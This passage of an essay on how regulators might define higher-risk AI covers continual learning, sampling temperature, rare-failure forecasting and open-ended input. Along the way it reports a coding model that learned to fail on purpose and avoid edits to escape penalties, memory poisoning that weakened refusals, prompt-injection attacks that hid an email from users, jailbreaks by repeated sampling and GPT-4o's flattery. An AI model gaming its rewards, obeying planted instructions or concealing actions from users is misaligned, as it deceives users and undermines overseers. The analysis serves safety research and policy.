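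A wider definition of learning gives a different answer. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three levels of learning after deployment. A system may adapt within one conversation and then start afresh, save information to an outside store and consult it in later conversations, or change its own parameters, usually its weights. The first two are already in wide use, and the third is mostly a subject of research. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) similarly calls an agent self-evolving if it updates its stored state while it runs, whether or not that state includes its weights.

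A trigger for general-purpose AI based only on weights that change in use would now apply to almost no systems. It would not cover the stored memories that did so much damage in the experiments by Shao and colleagues.

### Locked models in a changing world

A model that never changes can become less accurate when the conditions around it change. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) explain in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that changes in patients, clinical practice and measuring equipment gradually make a static medical model less accurate, and that an adaptive model can compensate. Medical imaging models have a related problem when they are used at different sites. In *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging*, Babu, Nehemiah and colleagues (2026) list sensitivity to differences between scanners and patient groups among the main obstacles to clinical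 use.

The best-known failure of this kind involved a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, sold the model to hospitals. In a 2021 paper in JAMA Internal Medicine, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking of patients. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

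The study shows that a fixed model can do much worse in a new hospital than its maker reported. It does not show that the model got worse over time, because nobody had measured it working well at Michigan beforehand. Wong and colleagues reported better evidence of such a decline in a second paper. Across 24 US hospitals, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% after the first COVID-19 cases arrived, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since the remaining patients were probably sicker, but staff could no longer rely on the alerts.

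A later study found a fault in Epic's model that updating would not necessarily fix. Fahad Kamran and colleagues reported in NEJM AI in 2024 that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 53% of the time when they counted just those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A model that kept learning from the same hospital records could learn to rely on those signs too, or come to rely on them more.

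Regulation can make decay more common by discouraging updates. Freyer and colleagues report that updating a medical device in the EU may require a new conformity assessment, and that the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell devices with a static model. A stricter tier for learning systems would strengthen that incentive. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding change plans like the FDA's to EU medical device law. Freyer and colleagues welcome the proposal but note that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee, and that US manufacturers have found that how much flexibility a plan gives them depends on what the regulator will accept.

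### The case for watching the whole system

Boris Babic, Sara Gerke, Theodoros Evgeniou and Glenn Cohen argued in Science in 2019 that medical regulators should concentrate on continuously monitoring whether a product remains reliable on new data, rather than on whether its algorithm is locked or adaptive. A locked algorithm is still used on new kinds of patients, and the relationship between symptoms and disease can change while it is in use. It may also produce different results for two very similar patients. In a follow-up paper in 2020, they called for a "system view" that also includes the doctors who use the software and the hospital where they work.

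The sepsis model bears out the first part of this argument. It was locked, and it needed exactly the monitoring they proposed. The second part has gained support from cases that had nothing to do with medicine and in which the weights either stayed the same or changed only through an ordinary release:

- In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the standing instructions that the model receives with every request.
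- In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI had started to use ratings from users as an additional reward in training, and said that this had probably weakened an existing check on flattery.

Retrieved documents can also change a system's behavior after deployment. Freyer and colleagues mention medical agents that query databases such as PubMed, a large index of medical research. If a hospital's agent looks up the recommended dose of a drug, its answer can change overnight because someone has published a new paper, even though its software, weights and instructions are the same.

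But monitoring gets harder when the system is also learning, which weakens the argument. With a locked model, a hospital can rerun last year's test on this year's patients and attribute any drop in performance to the patients or the setting. If the model has changed too, the cause of the drop is unclear. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that testing after every change is not feasible for systems that adapt often and separately to each user. If a thousand offices each have an assistant with its own memory, evaluators can learn little about the others by testing one. Developers also tune their monitoring tools on the version they release, so the tools may miss new kinds of failure as the system changes.

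Babic and colleagues are therefore right that being locked is a poor sign of safety, but knowing whether a system is locked still helps a regulator determine how long a test result remains valid and how often to repeat the test. Whether learning raises or lowers the risk of harm probably depends on the quality of the feedback. An adaptive medical model with reliable diagnoses to learn from may well outperform a static one, but an agent that learns from customer ratings may learn to give refunds because refunds raise its ratings.

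### Nightly retraining and stored lessons

Machinery makers could avoid a trigger based on learning in use by retraining a locked model every month. The coding-assistant company Cursor already retrains in batches, far more often, for commercial reasons. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of small pieces of text from users' sessions with its Composer model and turns their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, runs a set of tests and releases the new version if the tests show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours.

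The weights don't change between releases, so under a narrow definition Cursor sells a series of locked models. Its users could use more than a hundred of them in a month. A regulator might argue that the whole automated cycle is a learning system, but the definition would have to cover that explicitly.

The tests before each release remove some of the risk, but Cursor's experience shows how quickly a model can pick up bad habits. At one stage the company discarded failed attempts to use a tool from the training data. Its model, Composer, learned to fail in this way deliberately on tasks it was likely to get wrong, because it then received no penalty. Later it learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. Staff noticed the second habit through monitoring and changed the reward. Otherwise, the model would have edited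 less and less code. A poor coding assistant is mostly a nuisance, but the same process could teach a safety component to avoid whatever its maker happens to penalise.

Developers can also avoid such a trigger by leaving the weights unchanged and storing the lessons elsewhere. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions for recurring mistakes and useful methods, then rewrites the agent's memory. Developers can review the changes or let them take effect automatically. According to Anthropic, the legal software company Harvey completed about six times as many tasks in its own tests with the feature. Developers therefore have good reasons unrelated to regulation to adopt this kind of learning, which a trigger based on weight changes would miss.

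Moving lessons out of the weights has one safety benefit. The Oxford article notes that a developer can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. But someone has to find the harmful entry first. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* warns that a poisoned memory becomes hard to distinguish from legitimate ones as the agent's behaviour adjusts to it. And the coding agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment lost almost half of its refusals because of a few summaries of successful repairs, which a reviewer would have had little reason to delete.

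A regulator could close both gaps by asking whether a system's behaviour can change in lasting ways before anyone has tested the change. This criterion would cover automatic memory updates but not properly tested monthly releases. It would also cover nearly every chatbot that remembers its users, so it would need a second condition, like the safety function in the machinery rules.

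## Randomness in a model's outputs

Even a language model that is no longer being updated can give different answers to the same question, because the software that runs it usually chooses each piece of text partly at random. Recent measurements suggest that turning this randomness off changes error rates only modestly for most models, and sometimes raises them. The EU's AI Act does not use random sampling to assign tiers, though a regulator worried about unpredictable AI might see it as an obvious trigger.

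### How sampling works

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each new token, the system takes these steps:

1. The model processes the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher score means a more likely continuation.
2. The software converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. It draws a random number and uses it to choose a token, so that a token with a probability of 20% comes up about one time in five.
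4. It adds the token to the text and starts again.

The formula in the second step is called softmax. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where e is about 2.718 and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the leading token gets more of the probability. A high temperature narrows them.

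Suppose a model is completing the sentence "Take this tablet with" and has only three words to choose from. It gives "water" a score of 2, "food" 1 and "milk" 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The probability of "water" is therefore 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5%.

| Temperature | "water" | "food" | "milk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
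| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | about 2 in a billion |

At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and picks the token with the highest score. Engineers call this greedy decoding.

To choose a word at a temperature of 1, the software can assign "water" the numbers from 0 to 0.665, "food" the numbers from 0.665 to 0.910, and "milk" the rest. If it then draws 0.80 at random, the sentence continues with "food". At a temperature of 0.5, the same random number would give "water". The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a value called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same series. The model is not involved in the draw, and its scores for a given text are the same at every temperature.

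### Repeatable, predictable and safe

A system is repeatable if the same input always gives the same output. It is predictable if someone can say in advance what it will do with an input that nobody has tried. It is safe if what it does is unlikely to hurt anyone. People writing a rule about random outputs can easily confuse these properties.

A fixed seed or a temperature of zero at most makes a model's outputs repeatable, which is not enough to predict its output for a new input. Hash functions, which many websites use to store passwords, have the same limitation. The same password and settings always produce the same string of characters, but nobody can tell what string a new password will produce without running the function. Similarly, someone who has asked a language model 10,000 questions at temperature zero knows how it answers those questions, but its answer to the next one may be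 surprising even if that question differs from an earlier one by a single word. Testers cannot try every possible input, so some uncertainty always remains.

A system can also be predictable overall without being repeatable. A casino cannot predict where the next roulette ball will land, but it can estimate the year's takings quite accurately. Similarly, if a medical model gave a wrong dose at random in 1% of its answers, a hospital could plan its checks around that rate. A perfectly repeatable model might still give the same wrong dose every time it received the same patient record.

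### Why answers vary at temperature zero

In practice, a temperature of zero does not guarantee even repeatability. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines reported giving Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

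The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. In a language model, a tiny difference can determine which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks higher. After that, the two runs are continuing different texts, and their answers grow more different.

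The order changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software may add the numbers differently depending on the size of the batch. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is. A common explanation was that a chip's many processors finish their work at slightly different times, but Thinking Machines found that this was not the main problem, since repeating the same multiplication on the same chip 1,000 times gave identical results. When the researchers rewrote the relevant routines to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 of the model's answers were the same. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

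*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the chips a model runs on can also significantly change its responses, even with greedy decoding. The effect was especially strong in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, because a small rounding difference near the start can lead to a different line of reasoning.

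These findings make a legal definition difficult to write. A rule that covered any system with variable outputs would include a model at temperature zero on a busy public server, but might not include the same model on a private machine that handled one request at a time. A rule based on random sampling would cover neither, although users of the public server would still see different answers to the same question.

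### Rare outputs over many queries

Small probabilities matter when a system has many users. If each query has a probability p of producing a harmful output, independently of the others, the chance that n queries all pass without harm is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one harmful output is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each query has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, a million queries would produce ten harmful outputs on average, and the chance of at least one would be 99.995%. A tester who ran 1,000 queries before release would have only a 1% chance of seeing at least one. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the tester would need to run about 300,000 queries without a harmful output.

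This problem remains even without random sampling. At temperature zero, ignoring rounding effects, a given query either always produces the harmful output or never does. But if 1 in 100,000 of the queries users send produces that output, a million queries drawn from the same mix have the same 99.995% risk of producing it at least once.

Sampling matters more when someone sends the same query repeatedly. Each attempt is a new draw, so a user with a 1% chance per attempt of getting past a refusal has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 attempts. At temperature zero, the user would mostly get the same refusal again and would have to reword the request, which is fairly easy.

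*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate such risks before release. The method uses a query's elicitation probability, the share of sampled answers that show the unwanted behaviour. A query that gets a refusal in a single test may still have an elicitation probability of, say, 1 in 5,000. If users send n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful output is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Much of this risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a small test may include none of them.

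The method estimates how high those probabilities will go:

1. The developer measures the elicitation probability of each query in a test set of, for example, 1,000 queries.
2. It takes the ten highest values and converts each into a score, −log(−log p). According to extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values such as record floods, these scores should often rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries.
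3. It extends the line to the number of queries it expects after release and converts the result back into a probability.

In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of about 6 in a million, and the worst of 1,000 about 1 in 8,000. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 12 and 9, so a tenfold increase in queries reduces the negative logarithm by a quarter. If the pattern continues, it will be 6.75 for 10,000 queries and about 5.06 for 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 850 and 1 in 160. A developer that saw nothing worse than 1 in 8,000 in 1,000 test queries would therefore have reason to expect that 100,000 queries would include one about 50 times more likely to succeed.

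The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were that close. But the average error across all settings corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they give the developer false reassurance.

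Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate from the model's token probabilities, but an answer could give the same instructions in many other words. The test queries also came from the same source as the queries in the forecast, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails.

Jones and colleagues also applied the method to a case where sampling makes no difference. They gave a model thousands of standing instructions and asked it to choose between two actions, one of them bad, such as increasing its own power. If the probability of the bad action is above 50%, a model at temperature zero will choose it every time. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by five percentage points on average. Developers therefore need to look for rare failures whether or not their product samples at random.

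### What temperature does to errors and refusals

If random sampling were a good sign of danger, models should make many more mistakes at higher temperatures. Several recent studies have tested this, with mixed results.

*HalluHard* (2026) tests how often models make things up when answering difficult questions about law, research, medicine and programming. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was 60.0% at temperature zero and 59.6% at temperature 1, and GLM-4.7's was 77.1% and 77.5%. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), the effect of temperature on solving engineering problems depended on the model. The success rate of ministral-3, a lower-ranked model, fell from 54% at temperature zero to 42% at temperature 1. The results of two Gemma 4 models hardly changed, and a model that reasoned before answering did better at higher temperatures.

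The largest of these studies, Roig's *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), tested 35 open-weight models on questions about documents. Some questions concerned people or things that did not appear in the documents, so any specific answer had to be an invention. Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. In 53% of the combinations, the model invented least at one of the higher temperatures, and Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase fabrication for most models. The 53% figure supports this less than it appears to, because the study compared temperature zero with three higher settings. If temperature made no difference, one of the higher settings would come out best about 75% of the time.

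The study provides better evidence of a different fault that is more common at temperature zero, in which models given long documents repeat themselves and never finish their answers. With the longest documents, this happened in 2.59% of GLM-4.7's answers at temperature zero and 0.05% at temperature 1. At temperature zero, a model always chooses the most likely token, so it can get stuck in a loop that a random choice could break. A hospital or bank that turned off sampling for safety could therefore end up with a less reliable product.

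A model's overall accuracy rarely differed by more than three percentage points between its best and worst temperatures, while the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart. A regulator would learn much more by asking which model a company uses than by asking about the temperature setting.

Temperature has a clearer effect on refusals. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small models at four temperatures, with five seeds at each. Another AI model classified each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. At temperature zero, the classification varied across the five runs for an average of 7.8% of requests, partly because the classifying model was inconsistent. At temperature 1, it varied for 19.4%. Yet the models complied least often at temperature 1, in 3.0% of cases, perhaps because some answers were too incoherent to be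 useful.

The instability was also concentrated in unclear cases. Requests for copyrighted text produced by far the most changes of verdict, and requests about self-harm produced the fewest. A regulator that ranked requests by how much the answers varied would therefore place requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, above requests about self-harm.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven models at a temperature of 2, well above the usual settings. On prompts they had refused at temperature zero, the models still refused 91.9% of the time on average. But when a model had ten attempts at each of these prompts, it gave a coherent answer instead of a refusal at least once for 14.5% to 38.2% of them, depending on the model. The models had wrongly refused some harmless prompts, so not all of these answers were dangerous. On prompts that a model had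 answered harmlessly at temperature zero, only 0.7% to 1.4% of its answers at temperature 2 were harmful.

Howard and colleagues also found a way to preserve most refusals while keeping the randomness. Their software first generates the beginning of an answer at temperature zero. If it looks like a refusal, the software completes it and sends it to the user. Otherwise, it discards the text and samples a new answer at the high temperature. This raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3% and added no more than about 4% to the typical response time for other prompts. Two products with the same model and temperature can therefore differ considerably in the share of refusals they preserve, but a trigger based on sampling would apply equally to both.

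### Random sampling as a trigger

An operator that controls the temperature can evade a trigger based on random sampling by setting it to zero or fixing the seed. Some leading models no longer let operators change the temperature. OpenAI's GPT models in the *HalluHard* tests had no adjustable temperature. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports the same of Claude Sonnet 5. Google strongly recommends leaving Gemini 3 at 1. Even with these models, an operator could make the product repeatable for repeated questions by storing each answer and returning it when someone asks the same question again, but this would not make the product any safer.

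An inspector would also have trouble checking the trigger from outside. Asking the same question twice is not a reliable test, because answers can vary even without sampling, and a system that does sample can repeat a stored answer.

The trigger would also cover harmless uses, such as writing stories, and some beneficial ones, since sampling can make answers more reliable. In a method called self-consistency, the software generates several solutions to a problem and takes the most common answer. This works only if the solutions differ. A rule that put random sampling in a higher tier would penalise a developer for adding this check.

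Sampling is much more useful as a guide to testing. Larsen found that a single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, but only 90.3% at temperature 1. Three runs at temperature 1 raised agreement to 94.8%. Larsen recommends one run per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Testers should also use the temperature at which the product will run, since a model that refuses a request at temperature zero may answer it at temperature 2.

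A majority verdict across repeated runs is the wrong measure for serious harms. If a model refuses to help with a biological weapon four times and complies the fifth time, the majority verdict is a refusal, even though the model has helped. For such requests, testers need to count every failure and estimate the probability of failure, which may take thousands of runs.

The best argument for the trigger is that variable outputs make a system harder to validate and its accidents harder to investigate. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) notes that generative devices may give different outputs for the same input, whereas regulators could generally treat older AI models as reproducible. Suppose a hospital reports that its software recommended ten times the correct dose, but an investigator who enters the same patient record gets the correct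 dose. If the error occurs once in 1,000 attempts, the investigator will need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it again, and a similar number to check that a repair has worked.

If the software saves every input and output along with the model version, temperature and seed, the investigator can at least see what the patient's doctor saw. Running the same calculation again is harder, because the seed reproduces the random numbers but not the rounding differences caused by other users' requests. To prevent those differences, the operator would also need fixed-order routines like those of Thinking Machines, which would slow down the answers.

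## Open-ended input

A system has open-ended input if people can freely phrase or compose what they give it, instead of filling in fixed fields. In most language model products, the questions vary far more than random sampling makes the answers vary. Nobody can test such a system completely. Several US bills use open-ended input to help define which chatbots they regulate, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a system could do.

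### Counting the possible inputs

Suppose a clinic uses a program that reads a form with ten yes/no fields. There are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to fill in the form, and a tester can try them all in an afternoon. Those tests cover every form a patient could submit, provided the program is locked and always gives the same answer to the same form.

Suppose the clinic replaces the form with a text box that holds 100 words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^100 possible entries, or 10^400. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so a fairer estimate counts only the words that could sensibly come next. Ten sensible choices at each point give 10^100 entries. Two give about 1.3 × 10^30, and a tester who tried a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

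A system can accept a huge number of inputs and still be practical to check. A pocket calculator that adds two ten-digit numbers accepts about 10^20 pairs, but an engineer can show from the circuit design that it adds all of them correctly. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model, so developers have to rely on testing samples. Jones and colleagues note that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

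### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple way to calculate how much a clean set of tests can show. If a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues explained this "rule of three" to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), crediting the statistician James Hanley. The upper bound is the failure rate p at which (1 − p)^n, the chance of passing n independent tests, falls to 5%:

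(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation is good even for small samples. For 20 tests it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%.

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from damage to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the results were compatible with a true rate as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

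If an AI system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If people use the system a million times a day, that result is compatible with as many as 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the tests cannot show that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need three million clean tests.

The rule needs the number of tests, which companies do not always publish. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported failure rate of 0% with no denominator might not mean zero failures, since the developer may have rounded it. Some developers also let the model attempt a task up to 30 times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds, so the number of tasks cannot simply serve as n in the formula.

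Most real tests find failures, and after repairing those, the developer still has to consider the kinds it has not seen. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, devised a method for determining when the chance of meeting a new kind of failure in the next session has fallen below a chosen level. They tried it on records of about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge had helped to identify 538 kinds of failure. Establishing with 95% confidence that the chance was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average, whereas 30 tests without a failure would have been enough under the rule of three. The method needed more sessions partly because new kinds of failure kept appearing, and partly because it lets developers check the result as often as they like before deciding to stop.

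Skilled attackers can partly make up for having too few tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a few hundred clean prompts are good evidence against a harm that occurs in 1% of answers, but that benchmarks are far too small for rare, catastrophic harms. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A single failed attempt by that team would be as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark on which the unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and the safe one half as often. Kaur works for the research arm of a security company, which has an interest in skilled testing. The arithmetic is sound, but it is hard to know whether a team is that good.

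### Users and attackers don't behave like testers

All these calculations assume that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in real use. The whole result depends on this assumption for a text box, but not for a form with ten fields, where the tester has tried every possible input.

Even without meaning to, ordinary users send requests that differ from those used in testing. Testers may write tidy questions in English, while customers paste in half a contract, switch languages or ask about something that happened last week. Li and colleagues' method can correct for a difference between testing and use, but only if the developer knows what the difference is. If programming questions make up half the tests and a quarter of real use, the developer can give those results less weight, but it cannot reweight a kind of request it never tested. Jones and colleagues add that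 data from a trial release narrows the gap but does not account for later changes in what people ask.

Attackers deliberately break this assumption. A prompt that would turn up once in a million ordinary uses becomes common once someone finds it and posts it online. The failure rate then depends on how many people want to cause the failure, which no test of the model can measure.

### Instructions hidden in what the system reads

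Input also comes from sources other than the user. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them against the user's wishes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such attacks are especially hard to defend against because they arrive in outside content that neither the user nor the developer controls. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same stream of text, and it doesn't reliably distinguish between them.

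*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 leading models of late 2025. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A successful attack makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if it caused the harmful action and left no sign of it in the reply to the user.

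About 272,000 attempts produced 8,648 successes. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. These rates do not measure how often attacks succeed in ordinary use, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers often would not have. Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

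The problem still appears in newer tests, at least in smaller models. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, with rates of 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.9% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The two studies used different tasks and attacks, so comparing their averages does not show whether models are getting better or worse.

The models in both studies differed widely, yet all accept open-ended input. A tier based on that feature would include both the most and least vulnerable models in the competition, although one's failure rate was 17 times the other's.

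### Images in a fixed format

An image classifier takes a picture of a fixed size and returns a label from a fixed list. Users can't ask it questions, so on most definitions its input is not open-ended. Yet researchers have known since 2013 that tiny changes to an image can make such a classifier fail. In the best-known example, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published in 2014, a classifier recognised a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers changed the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, it labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

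The changes can also be physical. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier identified it as a speed limit sign in most frames of a video filmed from a moving car.

An image classifier can receive a vast number of different inputs even though their format is fixed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits. That is far more than the number of possible 100-word prompts. A regulator that used a text box as the trigger would flag a chatbot that suggests recipes but miss the image classifier in a car.

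### A medical tool with uses that nobody assessed

Open-ended input creates a different problem for laws that assess a product for a stated use. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, illustrate it with a hypothetical tool for detecting lung cancer. A general practitioner uploads a patient's records and a chest X-ray and types a request. The provider intends the tool to support referrals for suspected lung cancer in patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms.

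One doctor asks the tool to check an X-ray for signs of lung cancer, the use the provider assessed. Another asks it to rule out a lung abscess, and it answers that too. The tool is now helping to diagnose lung disease in general, although the software is the same and nobody has assessed it for that purpose.

Under EU medical device law, the provider should start with the intended use, estimate its risks, reduce them and monitor what remains. Onitiu and colleagues call this "forward-walking" and argue that it fails if the doctor's wording can change the use. Open-ended input also makes errors hard to rate. If the model invents symptoms that suggest pneumonia, the provider has to judge how serious that is across every lung disease a doctor might ask about. Further training can discourage plainly false statements, but an invented symptom can be a real sign of pneumonia that isn't in this patient's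 notes.

Their alternative, "backward-walking" risk management, starts with what the model can do:

1. The provider explores the model's abilities at a type of task, such as answering questions about X-rays, and asks what uses would follow from them.
2. It works out which questions the tool can safely answer, how doctors need to word them and which clinical need each one meets.
3. It records which errors it can reduce for each of these tasks, and why the remaining risk is acceptable.
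4. It uses the results to define or revise the intended use, and it monitors real use for questions outside those limits.

The existing steps of risk management remain, but the intended use becomes something that the provider has to support with evidence about the model.

*Do Specialized Medical LLMs Demand a Radically New Approach* (Smith and Price, 2025), a published reply, questions how new the problem is. Doctors have long used drugs and devices off-label, meaning for purposes the maker did not declare, and regulators already have to decide which limits to place on makers and which choices to leave to doctors. Smith and Price accept that language models have a wider range of abilities and blur the line between what a product can do and what it is for. But they doubt that a provider can distinguish reasonably foreseeable uses from all the others, and they warn that trying to do so in advance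 could become unworkable. They would put more weight on monitoring, much of it by hospitals and health systems. They also worry that backward-walking would give providers more power over how their own products are regulated.

The comparison with off-label use is fair, except that a doctor can check a prescription against the drug's label but may not notice when a reworded question falls outside the tool's assessed use. The tool will often answer such a question just as fluently. This supports the first half of the backward-walking method, in which the provider finds out what its tool will answer. The provider does not have to forecast every question. It could test the most likely neighbouring uses, make the tool decline the rest and check the logs for any uses the provider missed. Smith and Price recommend something close to this last step.

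Onitiu and colleagues are less convincing when they describe a medical model as learning new uses in operation. If the model's weights are locked and it keeps no memory, a new prompt reveals an ability it already had, which the provider could in principle have found before release.

### Chatbot bills and the limits of the trigger

Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, identify a group of US state and federal bills that define chatbots as systems that accept open-ended input and produce content their developer did not fully determine in advance. Most of these bills exempt systems that can discuss only a narrow topic.

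The federal example is the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), or GUARD Act. The original bill would have required every chatbot that met its definition to verify users' ages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the definitions could cover nearly any system that gives human-like responses, including search summaries and customer service tools. The Judiciary Committee sent an amended version to the full Senate in May 2026. It keeps open-ended input in the definition of a chatbot but requires age checks only for "AI companions", which are chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship or emotional interaction with the user, for example by expressing affection or presenting themselves as a character. Other public chatbots would mainly have to disclose that they are not human and avoid posing as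 licensed professionals.

Iowa moved further away from the trigger. The Iowa Legislature's *H.F. 2715* included open-ended input in its definition. The governor signed the Legislature's *Senate File 2417* (Office of the Governor of Iowa, *Governor Kim Reynolds signed the following bills into law*, 2026), which does not rely on open-ended input. The main question under that law is whether a public service's primary purpose is to simulate human conversation.

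Open-ended input means that testing will be incomplete, but it doesn't indicate how bad an untested failure will be. A recipe chatbot and a tool that recommends drug doses can have the same text box. Open-ended input also does little to distinguish between products, because nearly every product built on a language model accepts it. Suppose that 900 of a country's 1,000 AI systems accept open-ended input, including all 50 dangerous ones. The trigger would flag all 50, but only 5.6% of the systems it flagged would be dangerous, compared with 5% of systems chosen at random.

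Exemptions make the group smaller but bring their own problems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* notes that exemptions for customer service or research tools are hard to interpret because one chatbot often serves several purposes. Companies also try to influence the wording. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (NPR, September 2026) reported that technology companies were seeking state rules that would exempt some of their key products.

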